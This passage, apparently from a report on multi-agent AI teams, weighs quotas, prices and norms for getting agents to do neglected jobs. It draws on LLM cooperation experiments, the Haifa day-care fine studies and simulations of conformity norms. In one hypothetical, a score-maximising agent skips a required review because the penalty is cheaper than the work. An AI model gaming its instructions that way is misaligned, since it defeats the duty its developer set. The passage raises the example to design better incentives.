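Contracts are side payments, so their results are evidence about prices. Repetition and reputation come closest to norms, because players cooperate in the hope that others will respond in kind. But the players had no stated norm and could punish only by defecting. Mediation commits players to a shared plan and fits neither category. The study did not include quotas. The best result in each game also required every player to cooperate, so the models never had to decide which of them would do an unattractive job.

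Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, so the large differences in their results come from how the models behaved. Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and more information about the past reduced cooperation. A developer who wants to introduce a norm should probably state it, since a record of past conduct may not be enough.

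Of the four games, the public goods game is the closest to task avoidance. Contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain there, compared with 47% for mediation, 33% for repetition and at most 17% for reputation. In the trust game, however, repetition did better than contracts, achieving 89% compared with 78%.

A successful contract can also leave one agent badly off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A team's owner should therefore check each agent's earnings as well as the total.

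The researchers then simulated a population in which better-performing models gradually replaced the others. The average payoff rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. An operator that keeps the highest-earning models may therefore end up with a cooperative or a selfish team, depending on the rules in place during selection.

None of the experiments described so far tested quotas, prices and norms on the same neglected task, so any ranking of the three has to combine results from different games and different kinds of agent.

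### When a payment weakens a norm

Combining a payment with a norm can work less well than the norm alone. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than 10 minutes late. They removed it twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week.

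| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that the fine turned a duty to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini develop another, in which the fine gave parents information. Parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine suggested that they faced nothing worse than a small charge, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The money also went to the owner, so it did not compensate the teacher who did the unattractive job of staying late.

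Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* and again found that lateness rose under the fine, then rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

Later evidence from other settings points the other way. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied a fine for late pickups at 32 municipal centres in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort.

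Deschamps and Pénin attribute the difference from Haifa to these features, but they compare only two years in one town, so something else may have changed. Late pickups were also much rarer in Asnières before the fine, at about 0.6%, compared with about 5% in the Haifa centres that later introduced one.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the Haifa study into a survey with hypothetical situations. Fines reduced how often people expected to be late, and they did not find the predicted change in moral attitudes. People may not behave as they expect to, but the result is a reason not to assume that every fine weakens a norm. A small fine with no further consequences seems the riskiest.

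The explanation based on information could easily apply to prompted agents. Suppose a prompt requires every agent to review one document, which means giving up 2 points from other work. If the developer adds a 1-point penalty for missing the review, an agent that maximises its score now has a clear reason to skip it. A safer rule would set the penalty above 2 points and still require the agent to do the review after being penalised.

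A payment can weaken a preference that a developer has built into an agent, although an agent trained only on its own reward has no norm to weaken. In the earlier example of inequity aversion, four harvesters had 10 points each and a cleaner had none, so each harvester lost 2.5β points to guilt, where β is the weight on guilt. If each harvester pays the cleaner 1 point, the gap shrinks from 10 to 5 and the guilt falls to 1.25β. The payment therefore gives the cleaner more reason to clean but leaves the harvesters with less reason to help.

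### Norms of imitation and incentive pay

A norm can also harm a team by making its members too similar. In *Interactions between social norms and incentive mechanisms in organizations*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2021) simulated teams of four agents, each making four yes-or-no decisions. The value of a decision could depend on the agent's other decisions and on its teammates'. For two of the four decisions, agents could see their neighbours' recent choices and valued matching them.

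Following this norm generally lowered the team's performance, unless the agents' tasks were so similar that a good choice for one was usually good for the others. Rewarding agents partly for their teammates' results helped when their decisions affected each other and made no difference otherwise.

In a second simulation that year, reported in *On the effect of social norms on performance in teams with distributed decision makers*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall again found that conformity usually lowered performance. But the two papers' results differ for complex tasks. In the first paper, the loss from conformity shrank as the agents' tasks became more interdependent, while in the second it was larger for complex tasks. The agents in the two models used different rules to balance pay against conformity, which may explain the difference.

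Every agent in these simulations already had its own tasks, so the results are not evidence about avoidance. They do suggest that a norm of copying others can be dangerous. In Cleanup, it could lead all the agents to clean or all of them to eat. A norm of taking turns is better for a team that needs different agents in different roles.

### A decision sequence

The right response depends first on why the job stays undone, which the tests described earlier can help to establish.

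| Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot do the job, or the software has failed | Fix the skills, tools or software |
| Nobody knows whose job it is | State the duty and its priority |
| An agent has not learned to be useful | Improve credit assignment and require attempts during training |
| Agents wait for each other | Name one agent, by rota or by lot |
| Agents prefer more rewarding work | Compensate whoever does the job, now or in a later round |

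Only the last two causes require a choice among quotas, prices and norms. If agents are waiting for each other to act, assigning the job to one of them may be enough, because each is better off doing the job than letting it fail.

If agents prefer other work, the developer should next consider how much harm a missed task does. If missing the task once would ruin the project, the software should require exactly one agent to take it, however burdensome it is. When a little more or less work hardly matters, the developer can reward each unit of work and let the agents decide how much to do.

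The choice also depends on how much the difficulty of the work varies. If it is similar for all agents, a fixed rota is simple and adds little overhead. If difficulty varies and the software can transfer reward, agents can trade turns or bid for the job. If difficulty varies but the software cannot transfer reward, each agent can report a limited number of its jobs as hard, as in the linked decisions described earlier. A team that may break up before everyone has had a turn should compensate agents immediately.

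Norms are most useful where the software cannot measure the work well. For instance, it can record that an agent reviewed a document, but not how carefully. A quota or payment based on the number of reviews would encourage careless reviews. Instructions or built-in preferences for careful work may help, and so may having teammates check a sample of the reviews and report what they find.

The three-step project shows how these choices fit together. Missing one step ruins the project, so the software should require one agent for each step. The agents are copies of the same model with similar costs, so they have little to gain from trading. If they will do many projects together, they can use a rota. If they will do only one, the software can draw lots for the steps and equalise the agents' earnings with the transfer described earlier. This sequence follows from the theory and related experiments,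 but it has not yet been tested.

A developer who wants to combine two mechanisms, such as a rota and a payment, should test four conditions: neither, the rota only, the payment only, and both. Detecting that one mechanism changes the other's effect by 25 percentage points takes around 110 runs per condition, about twice the 55 needed to detect a change of that size from one mechanism alone. The developer should also withdraw the payment in some of the later runs, because in Haifa the damage became fully visible only after the fine had ended.
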